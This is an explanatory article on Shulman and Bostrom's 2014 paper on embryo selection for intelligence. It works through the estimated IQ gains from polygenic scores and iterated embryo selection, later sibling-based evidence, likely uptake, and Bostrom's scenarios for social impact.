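# Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper on embryo selection for intelligence, and what it implies for AI risk

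## What is the 2014 paper, and what did it conclude?

Embryo selection means testing the DNA of several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implanting the one with the best prediction for a chosen trait. Clinics have long offered a version of it to couples who risk passing on an inherited disease. In their 2014 paper *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement: Curiosity or Game-changer?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what might happen if parents used it to select for intelligence. The eight-page article appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. Shulman worked on the paper as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Bostrom, a philosopher, was then at the University of Oxford.

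Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, though large effects could build up over several generations. They thought it could allow very large changes if laboratories also learned to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells (stem cell-derived gametes). An embryo's own cells could then supply the eggs and sperm for the next round, so selection could run through many generations in the laboratory with no child born in between. They call this iterated embryo selection (IES).

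### From one gene to thousands

In IVF, doctors extract eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm, let the embryos grow for a few days and place one in the womb. A cycle typically yields around five embryos, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen that builds on Shulman and Bostrom's work with data from 2016 and 2017. Apart from a check for serious faults such as a missing chromosome, the choice of which embryo to place first is usually arbitrary.

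When a couple is at risk of passing on a disease, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read the relevant gene. A child develops cystic fibrosis, for example, only after inheriting a faulty copy of one gene from each parent. If both parents carry one faulty copy, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease. The test tells the couple with near certainty which embryos have it, and they implant one that doesn't.

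Intelligence has no such gene. Thousands of genetic variants each nudge it up or down by a tiny amount; Branwen uses 0.2 IQ points as a typical effect. To see what that does to a batch of embryos, suppose that at 1,000 places in the genome a parent has one copy of a version worth 0.2 points and one copy of a neutral version. Each embryo gets the useful version at about half of those places, as if someone had tossed a coin 1,000 times. The number of heads varies from one run to the next with a standard deviation of about 16, which comes to roughly 3 IQ points. Most of the luck cancels out, and selection has only the remainder to work with. (Real chromosomes pass on in long blocks, which makes the sums messier, but the result is still a bell curve.)

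Test designers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve in which the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. Someone who moved from 100 to 110 would overtake about a quarter of the population. IQ scores show how people rank against each other, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 70.

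### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a given population at a given time, that comes from genetic differences between them. For selection the relevant kind is narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the genetic effects that simply add up (the additive variance) and leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations of genes:

narrow-sense heritability = additive variance ÷ total variance

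In *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, a 2013 discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, Shulman roughly estimated the standard deviation of additive genetic effects on IQ at about 10 points, against 15 for IQ as a whole. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so this implies a narrow-sense heritability of (10 ÷ 15)², or about 0.44.

Heritability describes differences between people, so a figure of 0.44 does not mean that genes supply 44 of a person's 100 IQ points. It also does not limit how much schools or food can do. Height is more heritable than IQ, and average heights still rose in many countries over the twentieth century as diets improved. If every child had the same upbringing, heritability would go up without any change in genes, because fewer environmental differences would remain. Heritability within one population also does not explain why two populations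 have different averages.

### Why prediction is enough

A polygenic score turns all this into a number for each embryo. Geneticists collect DNA and trait measurements from a very large number of people. At each of many common one-letter differences in the DNA, they estimate how much higher people score, on average, for each extra copy of one of the two letters. The score is then a sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

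Here x is the number of copies an embryo has at a given place (0, 1 or 2) and β is the estimated effect of one copy. In 2013 the estimates of β were still poor. Shulman estimated in the LessWrong thread that picking the best of ten embryos with the data then available would add at most 3 IQ points, and he expected bigger studies to increase that gain several times over within the decade.

Embryo selection doesn't require knowing how any of these variants affects the brain, and most of them may not affect it at all. People inherit DNA in chunks, so a variant with no effect can be passed down alongside a nearby one that has an effect, and a study will pick up the first as a marker. Branwen estimates that as few as one in ten of the variants in a score may be causal. This is a serious problem for gene editing, because editing a marker leaves the causal variant unchanged. It hardly matters for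 selection, because the clinic only picks the embryo with more of the markers, and therefore more of the causal variants inherited with them.

A score with low accuracy can also still be useful, because a clinic only has to rank embryos, which is easier than predicting the exact trait value of each one. The gain from one round of selection is proportional to the correlation between score and trait, which is the square root of the share of variance that the score explains. A score that explains 4 per cent of the variance has a correlation of 0.2, so it delivers a fifth of the gain that a perfect predictor would.

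The correlation between markers and causes differs between populations, so a score built on people of European ancestry predicts less well in people of African ancestry. Part of what a score picks up may also come from the home, because parents with the variants associated with long schooling may bring up their children differently. That part doesn't help in choosing between one couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. The score's usefulness for selection therefore depends on its within-family accuracy, meaning how well it predicts differences between siblings.

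Live Science (2026) reported that the companies Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus now sell embryo selection with polygenic scores.

### Where the paper came from

The idea of IES was several years old by 2014. Shulman described it in 2009 in a short text, "What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?", the earliest source listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Iterated embryo selection*. He wrote it for The Uncertain Future, a simple forecasting model that MIRI had put online, and by his account the analysis dated from a few years earlier. The economist James Miller discussed IES in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*.

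In 2013 the philosopher Robert Sparrow published an article on what he called "in vitro eugenics", which is the same process as IES: deliberately breeding human beings in the laboratory through repeated rounds of making embryos and deriving eggs and sperm from them. Sparrow wrote that, to his knowledge, he was the first to explicitly discuss repeated use of the technique for reproduction. Shulman replied in the LessWrong thread by pointing to his own 2009 text. Another participant then found a 1998 paper on livestock breeding by Chris Haley and Peter Visscher, with a diagram that clearly shows the same cycle. The idea therefore seems to have originated in animal genetics, and Shulman's 2009 text may well be the first to apply it to people, at least among the works that anyone in the thread could name. Sparrow acknowledged Shulman and Bostrom's term in a 2014 article but, as far as the participants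 could find, never withdrew his claim to be first.

MIRI announced a preprint of Shulman and Bostrom's paper on 30 October 2013, in its *New Paper*. The abstract changed slightly before publication. The preprint reported a suggestion that genomics "will make it possible" to enhance human intellectual abilities, while the journal version said that genomics "may open up new avenues", alongside environmental measures such as education and nutrition. The central finding, that the effect of embryo selection would be significant but probably not drastic, did not change.

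### Why a few points would matter

The paper starts from human capital, the economists' term for the skills and abilities that make people productive. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it strongly affects how well both individuals and whole economies do, and that scientific progress depends heavily on it. On this view, a small rise in IQ is valuable for the same reason as a good preschool, and its monetary value can be estimated in the same way.

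Shulman worked through the arithmetic in the 2013 thread, where he said that his forthcoming paper with Bostrom would address many of the same questions. One IQ point is associated with roughly 1 per cent more income. He took the value of that 1 per cent from a report on programmes to prevent low birth weight, which estimated it at between $3,000 and $14,000 for a newborn. The range is wide because the earnings are decades away, and the report discounted them at 2 to 4 per cent a year while assuming that wages would grow by 0 to 2 per cent. If the discount rate and wage growth are both 2 per cent, they cancel, and a dollar of pay at today's wages that a newborn will earn at forty is worth a full dollar now. With 4 per cent discounting and no growth, it is worth 21 cents. This difference accounts for nearly all of the range.

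On these figures, a gain of 5 points would be worth $15,000 to $70,000 per child. In 2013, Shulman judged that selection did not yet pay for itself by the standards economists apply to preschool programmes, partly because no clinic offered it as an organised service, but that it should within a few years. He added that typical parents discount the future more steeply than the report did and would not find the higher wages alone appealing. But wages leave out health, longevity and marriage prospects.

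The 1 per cent figure depends on how researchers treat schooling. They often compare the incomes of people with the same amount of education, to isolate the effect of ability. But children with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, and the extra schooling also raises their pay, so this comparison leaves out part of the effect of a higher IQ. Shulman noted that estimates are higher when researchers don't control for schooling.

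Another participant raised a harder objection, that some of the gain may only be a transfer. If a child with a few more IQ points takes a place at an elite university, another child loses it, and society is no richer. Shulman replied that the wider effects are interesting but hard to estimate, outside obvious cases such as taxes and crime, and that parents probably do not care much about them. That is a fair point about parents, but it is a weaker reply for a paper on policy, because a government would want to know how much of the 1 per cent is new wealth, and wage studies cannot show that. Using wage studies here also assumes that an IQ point gained by selection would raise earnings as much as a point that someone has for any other reason.

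Later work has not changed the basic figure much. In *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes*, Lin, Lutter and Ruhm (2018) predicted gains in lifetime income from higher cognitive performance that were only slightly larger than those in earlier studies. They also found that the returns were greater for women than for men, and for black and Hispanic people than for non-Hispanic whites, more because of differences in hours worked than in hourly pay.

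In Branwen's analysis, the financial return on embryo selection depends heavily on how much an IQ point is assumed to be worth. For parents already going through IVF in the United States, using the polygenic scores available in 2016, he calculated an average loss of $358 per use at the lowest estimate and an average profit of $6,230 at the highest. He thinks simple embryo selection is worth buying but "more or less trivial in consequences" for society, whereas Shulman and Bostrom called its effects "significant".

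Average earnings are probably the wrong measure for scientific progress, because a small shift in the average of a bell curve has a much larger effect at its far end. If a whole population gained 3 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 390. That would nearly double the number of people at a level where a good deal of research talent presumably lies. This assumes that everyone takes part.

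### Policy, and the absence of AI

Shulman and Bostrom expected public debate to intensify once people widely recognised that genetic enhancement of intelligence might soon be possible. IVF offered a precedent, since approval of it rose sharply after the first IVF birth in 1978. Their findings also imply that if selection complements schooling and nutrition, a health ministry can judge it by the same costs and benefits, and has no reason to cut the others to pay for it. If a single round of selection has only moderate effects over fifty years, there is time to study the first children before many more follow. That reassurance does not extend to stem cell-derived gametes, so a government that wanted early warning of large changes would do better to follow stem cell laboratories than fertility clinics.

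The abstract covers human capital, feasibility, timescale and social impact, but does not mention artificial intelligence. MIRI made that connection in the 2013 announcement, commenting that IES might raise or lower the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. Bostrom also made it in his book *Superintelligence*, which came out a few months after the article.

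## How large are the estimated IQ gains, and have they held up?

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a perfect polygenic score. The best score tested on siblings so far would add about 6 or 7 points, and a couple going through real IVF should expect much less. The estimates for iterated embryo selection go above 100 points and rest on an untested extrapolation.

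Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has the fullest set of estimates, which he presents as maximum gains:

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Five generations of 1 in 10 | less than 65 |
| Ten generations of 1 in 10 | less than 130 |
| Cumulative limit, with all additive variants optimised | more than 100, less than 300 |

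The 11.5-point figure also appears in the 2014 paper. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos.

### Deriving the one-round figures

A short formula reproduces the simulation:

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(v ÷ 2)

E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score captures.

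The additive variance is divided by two because the embryos have the same parents. The average of two unrelated people has half the variance of individuals, so differences between couples account for half of the additive variance. The other half comes from the random shuffling of each parent's DNA, and a clinic can select only on that half.

With v = 0.5, the square root is 0.5 and the spread is 7.5 points. Multiplying 7.5 by the four values of E(n) gives 4.2, 11.5, 18.8 and 24.3, which are all the table's figures for one round of selection. So the figures assume that additive effects account for half of the variance in IQ and that geneticists know all of them. Half is a defensible guess, though on the high side. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) puts the genetic share above half under good environmental conditions, but doesn't separate out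 the additive part. Shulman's rough estimate from 2013, an additive standard deviation of 10 points, would reduce the 11.5-point gain to 10.9.

The formula also gives diminishing returns from extra embryos. Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds 7.3 IQ points, and selecting from 1,000 instead of 100 adds only 5.5 more.

Without a score, a couple would pick an embryo more or less at random, so the gain from selection is the difference between the best embryo and the average one. Some descriptions make selection look stronger by comparing the best embryo with the worst. The 2016 blog post, for example, mentions a gap of 23 points among ten siblings, which is twice the 11.5-point gain over the average.

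### How much of the variance can a score capture?

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, were to their knowledge the first to test the idea with real genomes. They took the DNA of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, used a computer to match them at random into 500 "couples", ignoring sex, and simulated ten embryos for each couple. Their polygenic score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gave about 2.5.

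That was the state of the art in 2019. Karavani and colleagues also calculated that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain for ten embryos to about 6 points, which is close to what has happened since. They slightly underestimated the gain from large batches. Using a simplified formula, they calculated that 1,000 embryos would give 1.7 times the gain from ten, but the exact values of E(n) give 2.1 times.

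The ceiling for v limits how much further scores can improve. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen pooled studies that compare the DNA of unrelated people and found that common variants could explain at least 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence. At 33 per cent, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 9.4 IQ points. He expects better IQ tests to raise the estimate above 44 per cent, and at 44 per cent the gain would be 10.8 points.

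Studies of unrelated people can overstate how well a score predicts IQ within a family. Early studies tended to pick up genes that are merely common in well-off groups, as the writer Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Alexander Gusev therefore used a large sibling study, which found that common variants explain only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. In his simulation of 100,000 families, choosing the best of ten embryos gained 6 points, and the formula gives the same result. More data can bring a score closer to that ceiling but not above it. At the time, the best public score explained 4.9 per cent of the variance, enough for a gain of about 3.5 points.

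Herasight, one of the companies that sell embryo selection, has since tested its own score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Among unrelated people, the score explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in a short reasoning test, while earlier scores had explained no more than 10 per cent. When the researchers compared siblings, the score's coefficient fell only from 0.406 to 0.355.

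This 0.355 (often rounded to 0.36) is a regression slope. When one sibling's score is one population standard deviation above the other's, that sibling does 0.355 standard deviations better on the test, on average. The scores of one couple's embryos have 0.71 times the spread of scores in the population, so the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.355 × 15, or 5.8 points. It is easy to misread 0.355 as the correlation between siblings' differences in score and their differences in IQ, which would put the gain at about 7.2 points.

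A good argument for a higher figure is that the UK Biobank test is imprecise. It has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and when people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. This much noise makes any real relationship look weaker. Herasight's correction for it raises the slope to 0.456 and the gain to 7.4 points of underlying ability. On a full-length IQ test with a reliability of, say, 0.9, the gain would be about 7 points. That matches a reader's report, in a comment at Aporia, that Herasight's online calculator showed about 7 points for the best of ten embryos.

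This correction also explains much of the apparent disagreement with Gusev. A slope of 0.355 corresponds to 12.6 per cent of the variance, just under his ceiling of 14 per cent. If the tests behind that ceiling were equally noisy, the same correction would raise it to about 23 per cent, or a gain of 7.8 IQ points.

| Estimate | Share of variance (v) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect score | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
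| Branwen, common variants | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Herasight, corrected for test noise | 0.21 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Gusev, ceiling between siblings | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight, as measured | 0.13 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 0.04 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

(The table applies the formula to every row, which is why the last one comes out slightly above the simulated result.)

All of the researchers work for Herasight, the company whose product they tested, and own shares in it. They refused to publish the full method for building the score, and one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the article for that reason. The journal's editors published it but acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the 16.4 per cent. However, the researchers kept the siblings out of the data they used to build the score, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated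 the analysis with a score made from public data. Another team, using a different dataset in 2025, found a considerably larger drop between siblings. The 5.8 points are probably about right for people of European ancestry, but an outside replication would be stronger evidence than any further analysis by the company.

The gain is smaller for other groups. In a study of American children, Herasight's score kept 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, though the study had only 136 East Asian American children. If the same holds between siblings, the 5.8-point gain would fall to 3.8 points for African Americans and 3.4 for East Asian Americans.

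### From the best embryo to a child

All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, but many embryos don't. If the top-ranked embryo fails to implant, the clinic transfers the next one. With five embryos and Herasight's measured slope, the expected gain is 4.4 IQ points from the first embryo, 1.9 from the second and zero from the third, because the middle-ranked embryo of five is average.

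Branwen used data from two groups of IVF patients to model the whole process, including the eggs that never become healthy embryos, the embryos that don't survive freezing, failed implantations and miscarriages. With the 2016 score, the estimated gain fell from about 3 IQ points for the best of ten embryos to between 0.39 and 0.68 points. Today's scores are roughly twice as accurate, so a comparable estimate now would be about 0.8 to 1.4 points. The figure is higher for couples who produce many embryos.

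Whatever the average gain, the result for any one child is very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues worked through an example with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, close to the figure for Herasight's score. Even assuming that the score and the parents' own IQs together capture everything genetic, the child's expected IQ was 106, with a 95 per cent range from 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of falling below the population average. They also studied 28 large families with grown-up children, using height because they had no data on intelligence. In most of these families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

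Nobody has yet followed embryos selected for intelligence into adulthood. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, gives the same warning for disease, noting that such scores have not been fully tested in embryos and that the long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Herasight instead compared siblings and found that those with higher scores did modestly better in life. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income. Selecting the best of ten embryos would raise the score by about one standard deviation (1.09).

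### Why repeated rounds could do so much more

Shulman and Bostrom's way around the diminishing returns was IES, in four steps that *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes from the paper:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best genetic predictions.
2. Extract stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should mature within six months.
3. Cross the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
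4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

At six months a round, ten rounds would take five years. Ten ordinary generations take two or three centuries.

A clinic would have to search more than 10⁵⁰ embryos to find one that is 115 points above the average of its batch, because 115 points is over 15 standard deviations. Ten rounds of picking the best of ten could, in theory, reach the same total with a few hundred embryos. A child's expected genetic value is the midpoint between its parents' values. So if the laboratory crosses two embryos that are each 11.5 points above average, their offspring will average +11.5 and vary around that new average, and the next round will again need only embryos that are mildly unusual for their batch.

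Ten rounds at 11.5 points each would give 115 points, but the book's table allows up to 130, or 13 a round. The most likely explanation is that the two figures count "1 in 10" differently. The best embryo in a batch of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the laboratory instead pools many embryos and keeps the top tenth, these average 1.75, because a lucky batch can contribute several embryos and an unlucky one none. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, that comes to 13.2 points a round. The table puts a "less than" sign before both of its totals because Bostrom expected the gains per round to shrink.

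The gains would also be smaller with any existing polygenic score. At Herasight's measured slope, selecting the top tenth would add 6.6 IQ points a round, so ten rounds would add at most 66. Correcting for noise in the IQ test would raise that maximum to about 85.

### Does the extrapolation hold?

A simple model suggests there is plenty of genetic variation for selection to work with, despite the worry that selection would use it up. If each variant is worth 0.2 points and both versions are equally common, it takes about 5,600 variants to produce the spread that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Someone with the better version at every place would then be more than 1,100 points above average. That number is not meaningful as an IQ, but a gain of 130 would be only about a tenth of the maximum possible in this model. Bostrom's limit of 300 is also far below that maximum.

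The tighter constraint is the number of embryos that the laboratory breeds from. With N parents in each round, chance alone removes about 1/(2N) of the remaining genetic variation per round. After ten rounds, about 6 per cent would be left with two parents, 60 per cent with ten, and 90 per cent with fifty. Strong selection speeds up the loss, so maximizing the gain in one round reduces the gains available later.

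Breeding from few parents also causes inbreeding. Most people carry some variants that harm a child only if both parents pass on the same one, which happens often in a small pool. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that IES would need either a large number of donors or "substantial selective power" used to remove these variants. With many donors, the children would be less related to the parents who raise them and more related to one another, which they expected to make IES less appealing.

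It is harder to know whether genetic effects still add up so far outside the normal range. A gain of 100 points is 6.7 standard deviations. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 77 billion would naturally score that high, or perhaps one or two people in all of history. This fits the book's remark that people conceived through IES might on average match or somewhat exceed the most intelligent person who has ever lived. But geneticists estimated the effects in ordinary people, who carry a mixture of better and worse gene variants, so we can't tell from their data whether thousands of the better variants would still help when combined in one person.

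It is also unclear what an IQ of 200 would mean, because IQ tests are scaled on a few thousand people, none of whom are near that level. The "100+ points" are better read as a claim about DNA than as a forecast of a test score. They mean that the embryo would carry far more of the favourable variants than anyone alive.

Side effects grow with the gain. Gusev cites genetic correlations between IQ and other traits, including 0.21 with autism and −0.25 with conscientiousness. If the correlation with conscientiousness held throughout, one round with a gain of 5.8 points would lower conscientiousness by 0.14 genetic standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. A gain of 100 points would lower it by 2.4. Herasight found less cause for concern when it checked its score against 20 psychological traits in children. Higher scores went with fewer ADHD symptoms, and the link with autistic traits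 was weakly negative. However, that check compared children from different families, so differences between their homes may explain some of the pattern. A laboratory could also select on several traits at once, though this would protect only traits that have been measured. Bostrom notes in the book that IES would have selection power to spare for this.

The usual reply to these doubts is that breeders have already produced very large gains in plants and animals. Researchers at the University of Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896 and raised it from about 5 per cent of the kernel to around 20, far beyond anything in the original plants. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, though many have leg and heart problems. These results show that additive selection can move a trait well outside its starting range.

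Gusev finds the comparison with animal breeding baffling. He argues that the dispute is about how much selection yields with realistic numbers for people, not whether it works, and that breeders can control the environment in ways that parents can't. Following Karavani and colleagues, he adds that animal breeding generally relies on short generations and on picking the best sires from very large populations, rather than on choosing among embryos. These are good reasons not to expect much from one round of IVF, but they are weaker against IES, which would have short generations by design and could draw on many donors.

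Animal breeders raise each generation, measure it, discard the animals that turned out badly and correct their predictions. IES lacks this check because no embryo grows up between rounds, so an error in the score would accumulate for ten rounds before anyone could see it. The score would also become less accurate with each round, because reshuffling the DNA separates some markers from the causal variants they stand for. A laboratory could pause every few rounds and let some embryos grow into adults to check the predictions, but each pause would take twenty years.

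## How many people would use it, and how soon would it matter?

Companies began selling embryo selection for intelligence at roughly the time Bostrom expected. Few people buy it so far, and the first children chosen this way will not start work before the 2040s. The larger social effects in Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios also require either far more IVF births than clinics now produce or human eggs grown from stem cells, which are not yet available.

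### Twelve scenarios

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, presented a grid that combines three levels of use with four levels of gain. He adapted it from one in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, and the entries here paraphrase the book's version.

| Share of births | Best of 2 embryos (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) | IES (100+ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
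| About 0.25%, "marginal fertility practice" | Negligible in one generation; the controversy matters more | Same as for 4 points | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs | Selected people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
| 10%, "elite advantage" | Slight at first; a visible edge for a minority once other traits count too | A large fraction of Harvard undergraduates; the second generation dominates demanding professions | Selected people dominate science, law, medicine and engineering in the first generation | "Posthumanity" |
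| Over 90%, "new normal" | Far fewer learning disabilities; the second generation has over twice as many people above high IQ thresholds | Much more education and income; a manyfold increase at the top in the second generation | IQs typical of eminent scientists become 10 times as common, then thousands of times | "Posthumanity" |

"Posthumanity" is Bostrom's word for a population whose abilities go far beyond those of anyone alive today.

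A bell curve is enough to check several of these entries. Take an IQ of 145 as the threshold for the most demanding work. Without selection, 0.135 per cent of people pass it. If selection moves the whole curve up, 0.3 per cent of selected children pass with a gain of 4 points, 1.4 per cent with 12 and 4.2 per cent with 19. Write a for the share of births that use selection and p for the share of selected children who pass:

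selected share of everyone above 145 = a × p ÷ (a × p + (1 − a) × 0.00135)

| Share of births | 4 points | 12 points | 19 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 7% | 65% |
| 10% | 21% | 53% | 77% | 99% |

The results fit Bostrom's descriptions well. If one in ten children were selected as embryos and gained 12 IQ points, they would make up about half of everyone with an IQ above 145. If one in 400 were selected and gained 19 points, they would make up 7 per cent, a noticeable minority.

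The "thousands of times" in the bottom row requires an IQ threshold above 145. One person in 740 already scores above 145, so that group could grow at most 740-fold. With a threshold of 160, a second generation with a gain of 38 points would have about 2,000 times as many people above the line. Bostrom's notes cite a study of 64 eminent scientists whose median ability was three to four standard deviations above the norm, an IQ of 145 to 160, so the entry holds only towards the top of that range.

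This arithmetic leaves out several complications. Always picking the best of ten embryos narrows the spread of the selected children's scores as well as raising their average. With that narrower spread, only about 0.8 per cent of them would score above 145, and their share of the people above 145 would fall from a half to two fifths. Couples who choose selection may also differ from other couples. If their children would have averaged 105 without selection, those children would already have made up about a quarter of the people above 145. The entries for a second generation assume that selected people mostly have children with each other or select again. A selected parent and an unselected one pass on only half the gain.

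The biggest simplification is the assumption of a perfect polygenic score. Herasight's sibling data imply a gain of 5.8 points from selecting the best of ten embryos, in which case the tenth of children who were selected would make up about a quarter of the top group. A typical IVF couple might expect a gain of 0.8 to 1.4 points after accounting for failed transfers and miscarriages. The selected children would then make up 12 or 13 per cent of the top group, only slightly more than their share of births.

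Parents will also care about health, looks and personality, and Bostrom points out that selecting for these reduces the gain in intelligence. A couple who gave equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait would get 71 per cent of the possible gain in each, so a gain of 5.8 IQ points would fall to 4.1.

### What people tell pollsters

Bostrom expects demand to rise, mainly because of how attitudes to IVF changed. According to polls he cites, 18 per cent of Americans said a few years before the first IVF birth in 1978 that they would use IVF to treat infertility, and 53 per cent said so shortly afterwards. The Conversation reports the same 53 per cent for August 1978, with 60 per cent in favour of IVF generally. The shift was probably real but less sudden than it looks, because the two figures seem to come from different pollsters nine years apart. In his notes, Bostrom cites a 1969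 Harris poll and an article on Gallup's archives, apparently Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* (2003).

Approval has also been a poor guide to use. In a 2022 survey by Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), only 6 per cent of Americans called IVF morally wrong, yet it accounts for only about one US birth in forty, and nearly everyone who can conceive without it does so.

Support for selecting on intelligence started lower. In the 2004 poll that Bostrom cites, 68 per cent of Americans approved of embryo selection to avoid a fatal childhood disease and 58 per cent to avoid cancer in adulthood, but only 28 per cent approved of it for "strength or intelligence". Approval was about ten points lower among women than among men and fell as income rose, although well-off women are the most likely customers.

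If selection followed the pattern of IVF, support should have jumped after the first birth. According to Astral Codex Ten, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with a polygenic score in 2021. Three years later, a survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School found that three in four American adults favoured screening embryos for disease risk, but only about a third favoured predicting traits unrelated to disease. That is close to the 2004 figure, though the questions differed. A healthy baby was enough to show in 1978 that IVF worked, but it can't show that selection for intelligence does, and the evidence that might change minds will take decades to appear.

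Polls on approval may still understate how many people would use embryo selection if it were offered to them. Meyer and colleagues ran an experiment on 6,823 Americans, weighted to represent the country, and asked each about one of three services: embryo selection, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants had to imagine that the service was free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. For the two genetic services, they also had to assume that the procedure was safe and they were already using IVF.

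| Service | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it | More likely than not to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Embryo selection | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |

So nearly two in five would probably select an embryo for a two-point rise in the chance of getting into a good college. People under 35 were more interested (an average chance of 48 per cent), as were graduates (48 per cent, against 40 for people without a degree). In the 2004 poll, by contrast, the best educated were slightly less favourable than the least educated.

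Meyer and colleagues assumed that the service was free and that IVF was already under way. Those are large assumptions, and the researchers say they did not measure whether anyone would start IVF to select embryos. Their figures are best read as potential demand among IVF patients. If 38 per cent of those patients selected for intelligence, their children would make up about 1 per cent of US births, which is between the first and second rows of Bostrom's grid.

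A newer study in *Nature Human Behaviour* came closer to testing a real decision. Dolan (2026) reports in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* that people asked in the abstract preferred screening for disease to screening for traits like intelligence, although 61 per cent were willing to screen for non-medical traits. But when 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The wording probably contributed to this result, since avoiding a low IQ sounds more like preventing a disease than seeking a high IQ does, and clinics can choose their wording too.

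### Reluctance and competition

Experience with Down's syndrome screening gives reason to doubt that embryo selection for intelligence would be widely used. The test is easy and raising a child with the condition can be very demanding, yet many expectant parents decline testing because they would not end a pregnancy whatever the result. Those who do act on a diagnosis mostly do so because they fear the burden of care. Couples would not have that motive for seeking a few extra IQ points, and the benefits would come decades later and go to the child.

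The comparison isn't perfect. A young woman who skips the test runs a risk of about one in a thousand, so the test would rarely change anything for her, while selection improves the odds a little for every couple who uses it. Selection also happens before pregnancy, which removes the question of abortion but not the objection to discarding embryos.

IVF itself is a harder obstacle. It requires surgery, long waits and weeks of hormone injections, and the fertility doctor Ruth Lathi told Axios (2025) that going through it purely for polygenic screening adds stress "with no proven benefit". Another doctor, Lucky Sekhon, does not even advise patients who have already frozen embryos to test them before trying to conceive naturally. For selection for intelligence to reach 10 per cent of births in the United States, the country would need about four times as many IVF births as it has now, and nearly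 every couple using IVF would have to select for intelligence.

Bostrom replied that competition would weaken this reluctance. Once parents saw selected children taking the places at elite schools, they would want the same for their own, and he thought attitudes could change in as little as a decade after the technology had been shown to have a substantial benefit. Countries would face similar pressure. He expected Germany to avoid selection because of its history of eugenics, but thought China or Singapore might promote it and that other countries would then follow for fear of becoming "cognitive backwaters".

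Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight already push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Meyer and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could want a more equal society and still buy an advantage for their own child. But when they told participants that nine in ten people in their position used selection, instead of one in ten, the average stated chance of using it rose by only 5 percentage points. The effect could be larger in real life, where parents would see selected children in their own child's classroom instead of reading a sentence about them in a survey.

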